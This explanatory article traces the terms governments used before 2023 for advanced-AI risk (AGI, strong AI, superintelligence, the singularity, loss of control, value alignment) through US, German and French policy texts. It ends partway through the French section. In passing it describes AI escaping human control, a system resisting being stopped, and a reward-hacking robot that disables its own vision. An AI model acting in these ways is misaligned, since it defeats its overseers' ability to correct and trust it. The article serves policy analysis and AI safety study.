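# The words governments used for the risks of advanced AI before 2023

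## The terms, their definitions and their first uses

Before 2023, few governments had written about the possibility that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could harm humanity as a whole or escape human control, and those that had shared no common name for it. In October 2016, the White House wrote of "super-intelligent General AI", which it considered too distant to shape current policy. In September 2021, the UK government wrote of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", a long-term risk that it said it took seriously. Officials and legislators elsewhere used the terms strong AI, the singularity, superintelligence, loss of control, controllability and value alignment.

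Governments' vocabulary for AI risk changed in 2023. The UK built its 2023 AI Safety Summit around "frontier AI", and "general-purpose AI" became a central category of the European Union's AI Act, as Matthijs Maas notes in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), a survey of the field's terms. The older terms are harder to interpret because researchers and writers coined them over more than half a century, mostly for purposes that had little to do with government, and some had changed meaning before any official used them.

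### General AI and narrow AI

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a hypothetical AI system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. Narrow AI means AI for one kind of task, such as translation or chess.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that self-copying molecular factories would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to stabilise, and that AI could lead to the same result. He reasoned that people limit arms production because they tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars, and that a general replacement for the human brain would remove this limit. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence by its usefulness, as systems that "rival or surpass the human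 brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle. He added that such systems need not resemble a brain or be "conscious".

Nobody seems to have adopted the phrase. It reappeared independently around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" by email. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM gives 2007. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after the book was named. This time the purpose was to name a research programme, and Goertzel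 concedes that the name is inexact because no real system will ever be totally general.

AGI is still loosely defined. Maas collects about twenty definitions based on task performance and three more based on economic effect. One requires a system that can solve almost all the tasks humans can solve. Another requires only human-level performance on "a wide range of tasks", which a system could achieve while failing at many others. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an illusion of consensus, in which people share the term and assume that they share its meaning. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) raises a different objection, that AI could change society drastically without ever matching a person across the board. A policy that waits for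 human-level AI may therefore be waiting for the wrong event. Maas replies to the complaint about vagueness that "the environment" has no settled definition either, yet governments still make environmental policy. This seems fair up to a point, but environmental laws bind people through narrower terms, with limits and lists of substances, and before 2023 official writers on general AI had no such terms to use.

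### Strong AI

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same thing, in contrast to "narrow AI". Goertzel rejected that term, partly because philosophers were already using it and partly because its natural opposite is "weak AI", an odd name for a chess computer as strong as Deep Blue.

The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for a thesis about minds. On the weak view, a computer is a useful tool for studying the mind. On the strong view, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" that literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them too. Searle set out the strong view to refute it. He directed his argument at a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. The program could work out, for example, that a man who was served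 a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying had not eaten it.

Searle's counter-example is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which shapes to hand back when he receives certain other shapes. He becomes so good at this that people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program does, yet he understands no Chinese, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding. Critics at Berkeley answered that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the systems view can say that a second, Chinese-speaking mind would then exist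 within the man. Searle's answer to that relies heavily on how absurd he finds the idea.

Searle stipulates that the answers in his story are perfect, so his argument doesn't limit what the machine can do. In policy texts, however, "strong AI" usually means AI whose performance equals or exceeds human intelligence in general. An official who reads that philosophers have refuted strong AI, and takes the term in the policy sense, will conclude that powerful machines are impossible, which Searle's argument does not support.

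### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The idea is older than the term. I. J. Good, a British statistician, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in a 1965 paper as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn improve on itself, and that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces a note in which Good traced the paper to talks in 1962 and 1963, and Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, found the same mechanism in a 1959 text by Good.

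Good was arguing for an ultraintelligent machine rather than warning against one. In his first sentence, which heads organism.earth's collection of quotations from him, he declared that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The collection leaves out this condition, but Vinge (1993) quotes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

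The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the standard word, although Vinge had used it in passing in 1993. In 1998 Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, among which he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) shortened this to any intellect that far exceeds people's "cognitive performance" in "virtually all domains of interest". Good had wanted to show what would follow from building such a machine. In 1998 Bostrom was mainly asking how soon one might arrive, and by 2014 he was mainly asking how people could survive it. In 2002 he introduced the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

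A hypothetical machine illustrates the differences between general AI, superintelligence and strong AI. Suppose it can do every mental task a person can do, exactly as well as a competent person and no better, but has no inner experience. It is general AI under nearly all of the definitions, and Gubrud explicitly said that consciousness was not required. It is not superintelligent, because it does not exceed human ability. It is clearly strong AI in the looser policy sense, but not in Searle's sense, provided that understanding requires at least the capacity for consciousness. Searle's 1980 test was understanding, and he later defended the claim that it requires this capacity in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

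A human-equivalent mind running a thousand times faster would be an example of what Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He doubted that this was the interesting case, because a dog's mind might never arrive at a human insight, however fast it ran. It is unclear whether speed alone would satisfy Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

### The singularity

The singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or follow events. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the word this meaning. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* is a short piece by Vinge in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. The entry also quotes his recollection that he first used the term on a scientific panel in 1982. His 1993 paper gives the fullest statement of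 the idea. He presented it at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, though the sponsorship is not evidence of NASA's views.

Vinge knew of an earlier use of the term. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching an "essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge thought von Neumann meant a great deal of ordinary progress. For Vinge, the essence was the creation of something cleverer than people. He listed several ways this could happen, including computers that "wake up", networks that do so, close links between brains and machines, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

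Vinge argued in his paper that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He allowed that people might still choose the starting conditions, but he compared this to setting off an avalanche and admitted that nobody could be sure which nudge was the right one. Readers who adopted the idea of the singularity from Vinge therefore also got a strong suggestion that policy was irrelevant.

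### Loss of control, controllability and value alignment

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term has no clear first use, because the words are ordinary English and the idea appeared early. Muehlhauser quotes Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control".

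Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in a 1960 *Science* article on the moral and technical consequences of automation that a machine may act so quickly that it does damage before its slower human operators see that something is wrong. If people start a machine that they cannot effectively interfere with, he wrote, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His warning applies to any machine that is fast, hard to stop and given a slightly wrong purpose, even if it is not superintelligent or general.

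Two later terms correspond to the two halves of that warning. The term for the first half, about interference, is controllability, the property of a system that lets people direct, correct or stop it. Engineers had a stricter meaning for the word, which the mathematician Rudolf Kalman introduced in the same year, 1960. In his model, a system's state x is a list of n numbers that changes according to the equation dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where u is the input that the operator chooses and A and B are fixed matrices. The system is controllable if some choice of u can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Kalman's test is whether the matrices B, AB, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, placed side by side, form a matrix of rank n, which means that the input can push the state in every independent direction.

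Two rooms that share one heater fail the test if both lose heat at the same rate and receive the same amount of heat. The operator can raise or lower the two temperatures together, but he cannot change how fast the gap between them shrinks, so he cannot reach most of the pairs of temperatures he might want.

Kalman's test for controllability requires known equations. Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data and come with no such equations for the things people care about, so an official who asks for "controllability" is asking for something like Kalman's property but cannot use his test to check for it. People also worry that an advanced AI system, unlike a heater, may have aims of its own and that being stopped would get in the way of them.

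The second half of Wiener's warning, about purposes, became known as value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what people intend or value. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's leading textbook, did most to establish the term, from about 2014. He wanted AI researchers to build machines whose objectives are good for people, rather than machines that are good at achieving whatever objective they are given. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) opens with Wiener's sentence and then expresses the problem mathematically as a game between a person and a robot. Both score by the person's preferences, but only the person knows what these are, so the robot does well by watching, asking and learning. This formulation leaves open whose values count when people disagree, a question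 that a legislature might consider its own to decide.

The UK's phrase of 2021 joins this vocabulary to Goertzel's. Non-aligned AGI is general AI whose goals do not match human ones.

### Four families of terms

Maas reviewed 101 definitions of 69 terms and sorted them into four families, according to whether a term describes what the system is, how people build it, what it does to society, or what dangerous things it can do. Among the official terms of the period, general AI, strong AI and superintelligence belong to the first family. None belongs to the second, which contains terms such as "whole-brain emulation" and "seed AI" (a simple system that improves itself). The singularity could go in the third, as an upheaval in human affairs, though Maas has no entry for the word itself, only for offshoots such as the "legal singularity". The fourth includes the intelligence explosion and "rogue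 AI", and loss of control would fit there too.

"Value alignment" and "controllability" fit none of the categories, because Maas deliberately left out terms for the kinds of AI that people ought to want, such as "aligned AI". "Non-aligned AGI" fits only partly, because it names both a kind of system and what is wrong with it.

The large number of terms in the first family is a drawback. Maas considers terms for dangerous capabilities the most promising for regulation, since a system can be dangerous without being general. He warns that words like AGI and superintelligence sound speculative enough to delay action, even where the speculation is sound. The guide *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* advises against using "superintelligence" with non-specialists because many of them associate it with science fiction. Officials may have ended up with these words because they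 already thought of AI as imitating people, and so naturally asked what would happen when the imitation was complete. Maas cites research by Krafft and colleagues, who found that policymakers lean towards definitions of AI that stress human-like performance, while AI researchers prefer definitions that stress technical function.

### What an official text commits a government to

A phrase's weight depends on the document it appears in. Statutes carry the most weight because their defined terms fix who must do what, and courts can enforce them. Almost all the official wording about general AI before 2023 appeared in less binding texts. The texts are ranked here by how far each commits a government, not by how much attention it attracted.

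| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | The government as a whole, usually through a minister | No legal duty, but ministers must answer for it and departments plan by it |
| Research plan | A ministry or a group of agencies | Steers public research funding; the money needs a separate decision |
| Advisory report | Experts or officials who report to the government | Recommendations that the government may adopt or ignore |
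| Resolution | A majority of a parliamentary chamber | States the chamber's view; seldom binds the executive |
| Parliamentary inquiry | A committee of legislators, after hearing evidence | Recommendations, to which the government may owe a reply |
| Recital | The body that passes the resolution or law | Gives reasons and imposes no duty |

Some documents are hard to rank. The White House report of 2016 made recommendations, like an advisory report, but it came from the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that coordinates science policy across the federal government. It is therefore closer to a statement of the administration's own view than a report by outside professors would be. A parliamentary inquiry normally produces two texts, the committee's report and the government's reply. In the UK, the government is expected to reply to a select committee within about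 two months, and the reply is the better guide to policy. If a committee writes that superintelligence deserves study and the minister replies that existing bodies are already dealing with it, the minister's reply is the government's position.

Resolutions need the most care, because they look like law. When the European Parliament asks the European Commission to propose legislation, the Commission may decline, though under the EU treaties it must give its reasons. A resolution's recitals are numbered or lettered "whereas" clauses that come before the operative paragraphs and explain why the chamber is acting. Legislators can use them to make a large claim about the future without asking anyone to act on it. Even in binding EU law, a recital has no legal force of its own. The EU's Court of Justice held in the 1998 *Nilsson* case that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from the actual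 provisions.

The weight of a statement depends on its wording as well as the rank of its source. Official writers use hedges, which are words or constructions that weaken a claim or distance the author from it, such as "notional" or "some predict". A national strategy that reports what "some predict" commits the government to very little, so a junior committee that states a danger directly in its own voice may have said more.

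## "General AI" as a name for something too distant to shape policy

In 2016 the White House used "General AI" for a machine that might one day matter a great deal but that policymakers could set aside for now. The term appears in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which a subcommittee of officials from across the federal government wrote after five public workshops and a consultation that drew 161 responses. President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, signed the covering letter on 12 October. The report covers many subjects, including drones, hiring and criminal sentencing, and its main passage on general AI and superintelligence fills about a page.

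### The definition and the forecast

The council defines general AI as "a notional future AI system" that shows "apparently intelligent behavior" and does at least as well as a person on every kind of mental task. It hedges with "notional," meaning that the system exists only as an idea, and with "apparently," which lets the council avoid the dispute over Searle's Chinese room, because a system that behaves intelligently meets the definition whether or not it understands anything. The definition is otherwise demanding, since a system that matched people at most mental tasks but failed at a few would not qualify.

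The council went on to say that a "broad chasm seems to separate" narrow AI from general AI, and that many decades of attempts to cross it by extending narrow systems had made "little headway". It explained in a footnote that narrow AI was a set of separate problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods. This argument depended on the engineering practice of the time and would lose its force if a single method began to work on many kinds of task.

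The council's Committee on Technology took its forecast from the "private-sector expert community", agreeing that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". Holdren and Smith were firmer in their letter, calling it "very unlikely" that machines would show broad, human-level intelligence in the next 20 years.

Other evidence in the report is less definite than either statement. A footnote gives the range of expert opinion on the arrival date as "from 2030 to centuries from now", and 2030 was only 14 years away. A later chapter cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Someone who accepted those odds but thought human-level AI very unlikely before 2036 would have to place nearly all of that probability between 2036 and 2040.

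More probably, the officials gave the survey little weight, and they had reasons to. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most forecasters expected general AI within about 20 years of making their prediction. A broader review found that technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip. But this record is as much a reason to doubt confident predictions of a late arrival as of an early one. If experts cannot forecast more than ten years ahead, the natural conclusion is that nobody knew when general AI would arrive, which is a weaker claim than "very unlikely".

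### From "some predict" to extinction

After the forecast, the council turned to what might follow general AI, at first only reporting what others thought. It wrote that "people have long speculated" about machines more intelligent than humans, and that "some predict" the chain of self-improvement Good had described, leading "in principle" to an "intelligence explosion" or "singularity". The council put both terms in quotation marks. In a footnote, it added that it was far from certain that growth of this kind was likely "or even possible", and that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after passing the human level.

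The council then described "a dystopian vision of this process", in which machines exceed humanity's ability to understand or control them. Computers that ran enough critical systems could cause havoc, leaving people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". This is blunt language for a White House report, and it makes permanent loss of control the better outcome. But the council presented the scenario as a vision rather than asserting it, noted that it had "long been the subject of science fiction stories", and added that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it.

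The council then described a "more positive view", in which machines work safely as helpers, trainers and teammates, and credited it to "many researchers". A reader would gather that researchers were hopeful and that those who worried were novelists and businessmen. That picture was one-sided, because scholars such as Good and Bostrom had developed the idea of superintelligence, and several researchers had discussed how to control very capable systems in their responses to the council's own consultation.

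Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote the report, was a convinced sceptic. He later published a series of blog posts, beginning with Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, where he called himself a "Singularity skeptic" and used "notional" again, this time for the singularity. He argued first that exponential growth does not produce a singularity. A quantity I grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its size, dI/dt = rI. It then doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. A literal singularity needs the doubling time to shrink towards zero, as it does when dI/dt = kI². Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect that of machine intelligence, and he thought that almost nothing in nature or society grew faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in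 a comment that human population growth had sped up over history, from about 0.001 to 1 per cent a year, although he agreed that limits must eventually stop such acceleration.

Felten's second argument, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018), is that exponential improvement in inputs need not produce exponential improvement in results. Over more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially, but the playing strength of chess programs, measured by Elo rating, rose linearly. That linear growth was still enough for chess programs to surpass every human player, and the White House report itself describes the top computers as much stronger than any person. Similarly, the footnote's gradual path beyond human intelligence would avoid an explosion but could still end with machines that people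 are unable to control. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that the hypothesis rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. His argument makes a sudden leap less plausible, but it does not show that slower growth would stop at a safe level.

### Why the fears were to have little effect

The council then gave its own assessment, which was that long-term fears of a superintelligent machine should have "little impact on current policy". This was partly because general AI was distant, but mainly because the council thought the right policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, while funding research on more distant capabilities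 and how to manage them.

This is a good argument, and it is stronger than a claim that superintelligence will never come. Let p be the probability that the fears are justified, and let U measure how well a policy a turns out. A government that wants the best expected result chooses the a that maximises

p · U(a, fears justified) + (1 − p) · U(a, fears unjustified).

If one policy does best in both cases, it does best however likely each case is. Officials then don't need to settle a question on which the experts' answers differ by centuries.

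The chapter on safety gives examples of the overlap. It borrows a list of problems from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, who imagined a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess and therefore disables its own vision. This behaviour would be a nuisance in an office robot and could be a catastrophe in a machine that runs a power grid, but much of the research that would prevent it is the same. Even Bostrom's institute, in its submission to the consultation, asked for work on this problem and on another from the same list, the supervision of systems whose behaviour takes a lot of effort to check. The council also said that people who build a system should not deploy it unless they can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable, a rule that applies to a superintelligence as well as to a self-driving car.

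The report pleased some of those who most feared superintelligence. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make such systems safe, called the report "very promising" and singled out its recommendation to invest in research on long-term capabilities. The council had also accepted that "prudence dictates some attention" to harmful superintelligence, as long as this concern did not become the main driver of policy.

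### Which policies would differ

The argument's weak point is the word "almost". When extinction is a possible outcome, a small difference between two policies can greatly change the expected result. Suppose that a scheme to track the most capable AI systems costs $100 million a year, about a twelfth of what the federal government expected to spend on unclassified AI research in 2016, and that it is useless unless the fears are justified. Whether the scheme is worth its price depends on p, which the argument was supposed to make irrelevant.

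Whether the fears are well founded matters most clearly for how fast a government should want AI to advance. The council recommended that the government give priority to basic and long-term AI research, and reported that more money would bring "faster progress on AI". It quoted Jason Furman, the chairman of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, whose biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". Faster progress is a benefit if the fears are unfounded, but if they are well founded, it leaves less time to solve the safety problems, and a government might sensibly fund safety first and general capability later.

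For oversight, the council wanted its subcommittee to watch for milestones that might signal that general AI was coming, and to report them to senior officials. It also wanted the government to follow progress abroad, and companies to keep officials informed. Researchers at the workshops had suggested signs to look for, including a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housework, and a single method that did the work of several. Another sign was transfer learning, by which a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

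These recommendations gave general AI a small, weak policy of its own. Companies were to report voluntarily, although the council itself warned that competition might make their laboratories more secretive. The recommendations on monitoring included no steps for the government to take when a milestone was reached. Language models have since learned to translate between many languages and to write Russian verse, which under the 2016 plan would have led only to a report to senior officials.

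Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, replied to the report on 27 November in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016). He criticized its remark that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knowingly understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence.

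He argued that if brains produce minds by physical means, engineers will inevitably build brains as good as ours and then better ones. Human brains are all roughly equal in intelligence, but artificial brains will differ in size as much as ships and buildings do. Rich people will buy the larger ones and use them to become richer. Eventually, he argued, ordinary people will not understand the language of the most intelligent brains, and so will have no part in the most important policy decisions.

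Hibbard therefore demanded that the public have a right to know the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems, and that the government search for powerful AI systems around the world, as it already did for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He granted that openness might teach criminals how to build dangerous machines, but Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests had shown that respectable companies could also hide wrongdoing in secret software.

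This is an uneven reply to the council. Hibbard gave no date for human-level machines, and something inevitable can still be centuries away. The Volkswagen case helps the council, because ordinary fraud is reason enough to inspect software without any theory about superintelligence. The proposal for a worldwide search does more damage to the council's argument. No government would hunt for AI systems as it hunts for nuclear weapons just to deal with biased hiring software, and such a programme would take years to build. The council's argument holds up well for technical safety research but fails for the pace of development and for oversight, where a government that took the fears seriously would have acted differently in 2016.

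### Obama's benchmarks

Obama put the same position more plainly. According to MIT News, *Wired* published a White House conversation between him and Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, on 12 October, the date of the covering letter. Obama contrasted specialised AI, already in use, with general AI, which he thought was "a reasonably long way away". Journalists did not always preserve this contrast. Crosbie, writing for *Inverse*, applied the President's phrase to the day when machines realise that human beings don't matter. Madanapalle (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships*, explained the distinction under a summary line that included the words "we might have general AI soon".

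According to MIRI's account of the interview, Obama had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He still saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing. He allowed that it might never come, but if it came over "three decades, five decades", later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

That last remark exposes an assumption the council also made. Waiting is safe only if general AI develops slowly and openly enough for people to respond. A sudden intelligence explosion or a secretive laboratory would break that assumption. The amount of warning therefore matters more than the date. Ten years of clear warning might be enough, while a fifty-year delay would be of little help to a government that learned of the machine a week before it was finished.

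### The term after 2016

In January 2017 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, completed a study for the Defense Department. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* treats AGI as a small "research area within AI" rather than a hypothetical machine. Researchers in this area try to build machines that can do any task a human might do. JASON considered the field's visibility among futurists, science fiction writers and the public "disproportionate to its size or present level of success". It advised the department to keep its AGI portfolio "modest" and to put more money into AI that augments people.

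JASON also objected to the phrase "autonomous weapons". According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the study, the group thought that "autonomy" confused the ability to follow complicated rules with the ability to set one's own goals. Existing weapons could follow complicated rules but were "not even a small step" towards setting their own goals. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* adds that JASON regarded fears of an existential threat as at best "uninformed". Yet JASON also found that neural networks worked in an "almost unknowably intricate" way and failed in ways that engineers had little intuition about, and warned that this might prevent the military from using them. Like the White House, JASON treated unpredictable behaviour as a present engineering problem and used the name AGI for something remote.

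Legislators then copied the White House definition almost word for word. On 12 December 2017, members of both parties introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, a bill to create a federal advisory committee on AI. The bill keeps both of the report's hedges, defining AGI as "a notional future artificial intelligence system" with "apparently intelligent behavior". Its examples of narrow AI, from strategic games to image recognition, also come from the report.

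"Notional" is a strange word to put in a statute. Read literally, the definition would exclude an AGI that somebody had actually built, because it would no longer be notional. The word doesn't specify a date, but a legal commentary on Mondaq took it to mean "not happening any time soon".

The bill's only substantive change to the White House definition was to replace the full range of cognitive tasks with "the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". A machine that could do every mental job but showed no emotional or social behaviour would meet the first definition but not the second, so the change made AGI more distant. The committee was to advise on the development of both AGI and narrow AI, but the subjects listed in the bill ranged from competitiveness and retraining to bias, privacy and rural opportunity, and none concerned loss of control. This fits the purpose that Senator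 Maria Cantwell's office (2017) gave for the bill in *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development*, which was to promote "an enabling environment" for AI.

Neither the Senate version, which died in committee, nor the House version became law. However, Congress enacted the bill's five-part definition of AI in general, nearly word for word, in the defence authorisation act for 2019. That act's definition leaves out AGI. The forecast became more certain as others in Washington repeated it. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a Congressional Research Service report written to inform members of Congress, gives it as "many decades" instead of "at least decades", and adds that experts "generally agree" on it. The statement omits the range that began in 2030.

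The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the President and Congress, used the term more loosely in its *Final Report* of 2021. Congress had given it the definition from the defence act. The report's chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Context* has a heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", which treats generality as a matter of degree. The heading doesn't suggest a chasm between narrow and general AI, although the commissioners still saw a "fundamental distinction" between the narrow skills of existing systems and human abilities. They were also more modest about prediction. They wrote that forecasting was difficult and that five years earlier, roughly when the White House published its estimate, few people would have foreseen systems that produce text "almost indistinguishable from human prose".

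At the end of 2026, halfway through Holdren and Smith's 20 years, "at least decades" looks much too confident. In June, an amendment submitted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Defense Department, which JASON had advised to keep its interest in AGI modest.

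## "Strong AI" and "the singularity" as names for what policy excluded

The White House treated general AI as a distant part of its subject that officials only needed to watch. Official writers in Germany and France used "strong AI" and "the singularity" as names for what their subject excluded. In 2007, however, a committee of the US Congress published a study that described the singularity as the next stage of technical progress.

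### The singularity in a congressional forecast

The Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007) is a 20-page study of engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. The committee advises Congress on the economy and cannot propose laws. According to C-SPAN's *Joint Economic Committee*, it released the study on 22 March under the name of Jim Saxton, its senior House Republican at a time when Democrats controlled Congress. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, welcomed the study in *Visionary Congressional report on nanotechnology* and named a staff economist, Joseph V. Kennedy, as the apparent author. The study therefore had little authority and was not binding on anyone.

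The committee took its timetable from Mihail Roco, who had chaired the federal government's subcommittee on nanotechnology. Roco expected four generations of products, from passive materials such as transparent sunscreen (2000–2005) to devices designed molecule by molecule (2015–2020). The committee added "a possible fifth" under the heading "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)". Citing a book by Kurzweil, it listed the assumptions behind such predictions: competition would keep driving technology forward, computers would begin to make discoveries too complex for humans, and technology would solve most of today's problems, including scarcity and ill health.

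The committee hedged by attributing the forecast to "some observers" and beginning its next point with "Whether or not one believes in the Singularity". It argued that daily life would change more slowly than science, because firms had taken over a decade to go from replacing typewriters to reorganizing their supply chains around the internet. But it did not dismiss the idea, and its passage on the singularity mentions no danger, presenting machines that outrun human understanding only as a source of solutions.

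The committee also explained the singularity incorrectly. It wrote that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where the growth rate becomes "almost infinite", but, as Felten later pointed out, exponential growth has no such point. The sharp bend in such graphs depends on the scale of the axes. An official who saw the singularity explained this way had good reason to distrust the idea.

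### Germany's "weak" approach

The German government at first defined AI without mentioning strong AI. *Konkrete Ziele und Vorhaben der Bundesregierung im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), its April reply to written questions from the Greens in the Bundestag, describes AI as a branch of computer science with five fields of research. The Greens' preamble had mentioned gloomy forecasts of "gefährlichen Superintelligenzen" (dangerous superintelligences). The government did not answer that point directly, but it wrote that AI is software, so it is subject to the limits that theoretical computer science has proved. This is true, but those limits concern problems that no program can solve in general, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Nobody has shown that people can solve those problems either, so the limits do not keep machines below human ability.

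By November the government was using the distinction between "strong" and "weak" AI. The left-wing party Die Linke asked which definition of AI the planned strategy used, especially for deciding what to fund. In the German Federal Government's *Erarbeitung einer KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (2018), the education and research ministry replied that the government was guided by "den Positionen der sogenannten „schwachen“ KI" (the positions of so-called "weak" AI).

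The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), which three ministries wrote together, followed later that month and included plans to spend about €3 billion by 2025. The official English version defines strong AI as systems with "the same intellectual capabilities as humans" or greater ones, and weak AI as systems that apply mathematics and computer science to particular problems. The government adopts "the 'weak' approach" and lists the same five fields as in April.

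The definition separates strong AI from weak AI by capability and does not mention consciousness. The philosophical debate still shows elsewhere in the ministries' wording. They wrote of "positions" and divided AI researchers into two groups, as if strong and weak AI were schools of thought. They also put "understanding" in quotation marks when they listed the analysis of language as a field of weak AI, which fits Searle's view that running a program is not enough for understanding.

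The boundary is odd because the definition treats strong AI as a level of ability but weak AI as a way of working, in which engineers take one problem at a time. A laboratory following the weak approach could solve one problem after another with increasingly general methods and end up with a system that meets the definition of strong AI. The strategy's list covers machine learning, language, robotics and automated proof, so it includes nearly every technique that might lead to strong AI. The ministries also describe weak systems as "capable of self-optimisation", though they probably meant only that such systems learn from data.

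The exclusion therefore had little effect on research. In its reply to Die Linke, the German Federal Government said that its definition of AI did not restrict funding instruments. The definition did, however, restrict the outcomes that the strategy planned for. This fits badly with the strategy's foreword, in which the government says that society must anticipate future developments, including risks, "as far as is possible".

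In a later reply to the Bundestag, the German Federal Government said it would update the strategy to keep up with a very dynamic field and was following the work of the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI, whose final report was due after the summer recess of 2020. The terms still needed explaining the following year. Röser (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, begins from the strategy's use of "schwache" and "starke KI". In a foreword to that paper, Roman Englert, a professor of AI, asks whether the strategy is adequate for such fast-developing applications.

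### France's "demystified" AI

In France, the exclusion was part of an effort to calm the public. OPECST, the French parliament's joint office for assessing science and technology, took up AI in February 2016 at the request of a Senate committee. It appointed a deputy, Claude de Ganay, and a senator, Dominique Gillot, who had little more than six months for their inquiries. De Ganay and Gillot (2017) titled their report *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (For a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence). They explained that they chose "demystified" because public resistance to AI came largely from catastrophist visions "sans fondement" (without foundation).

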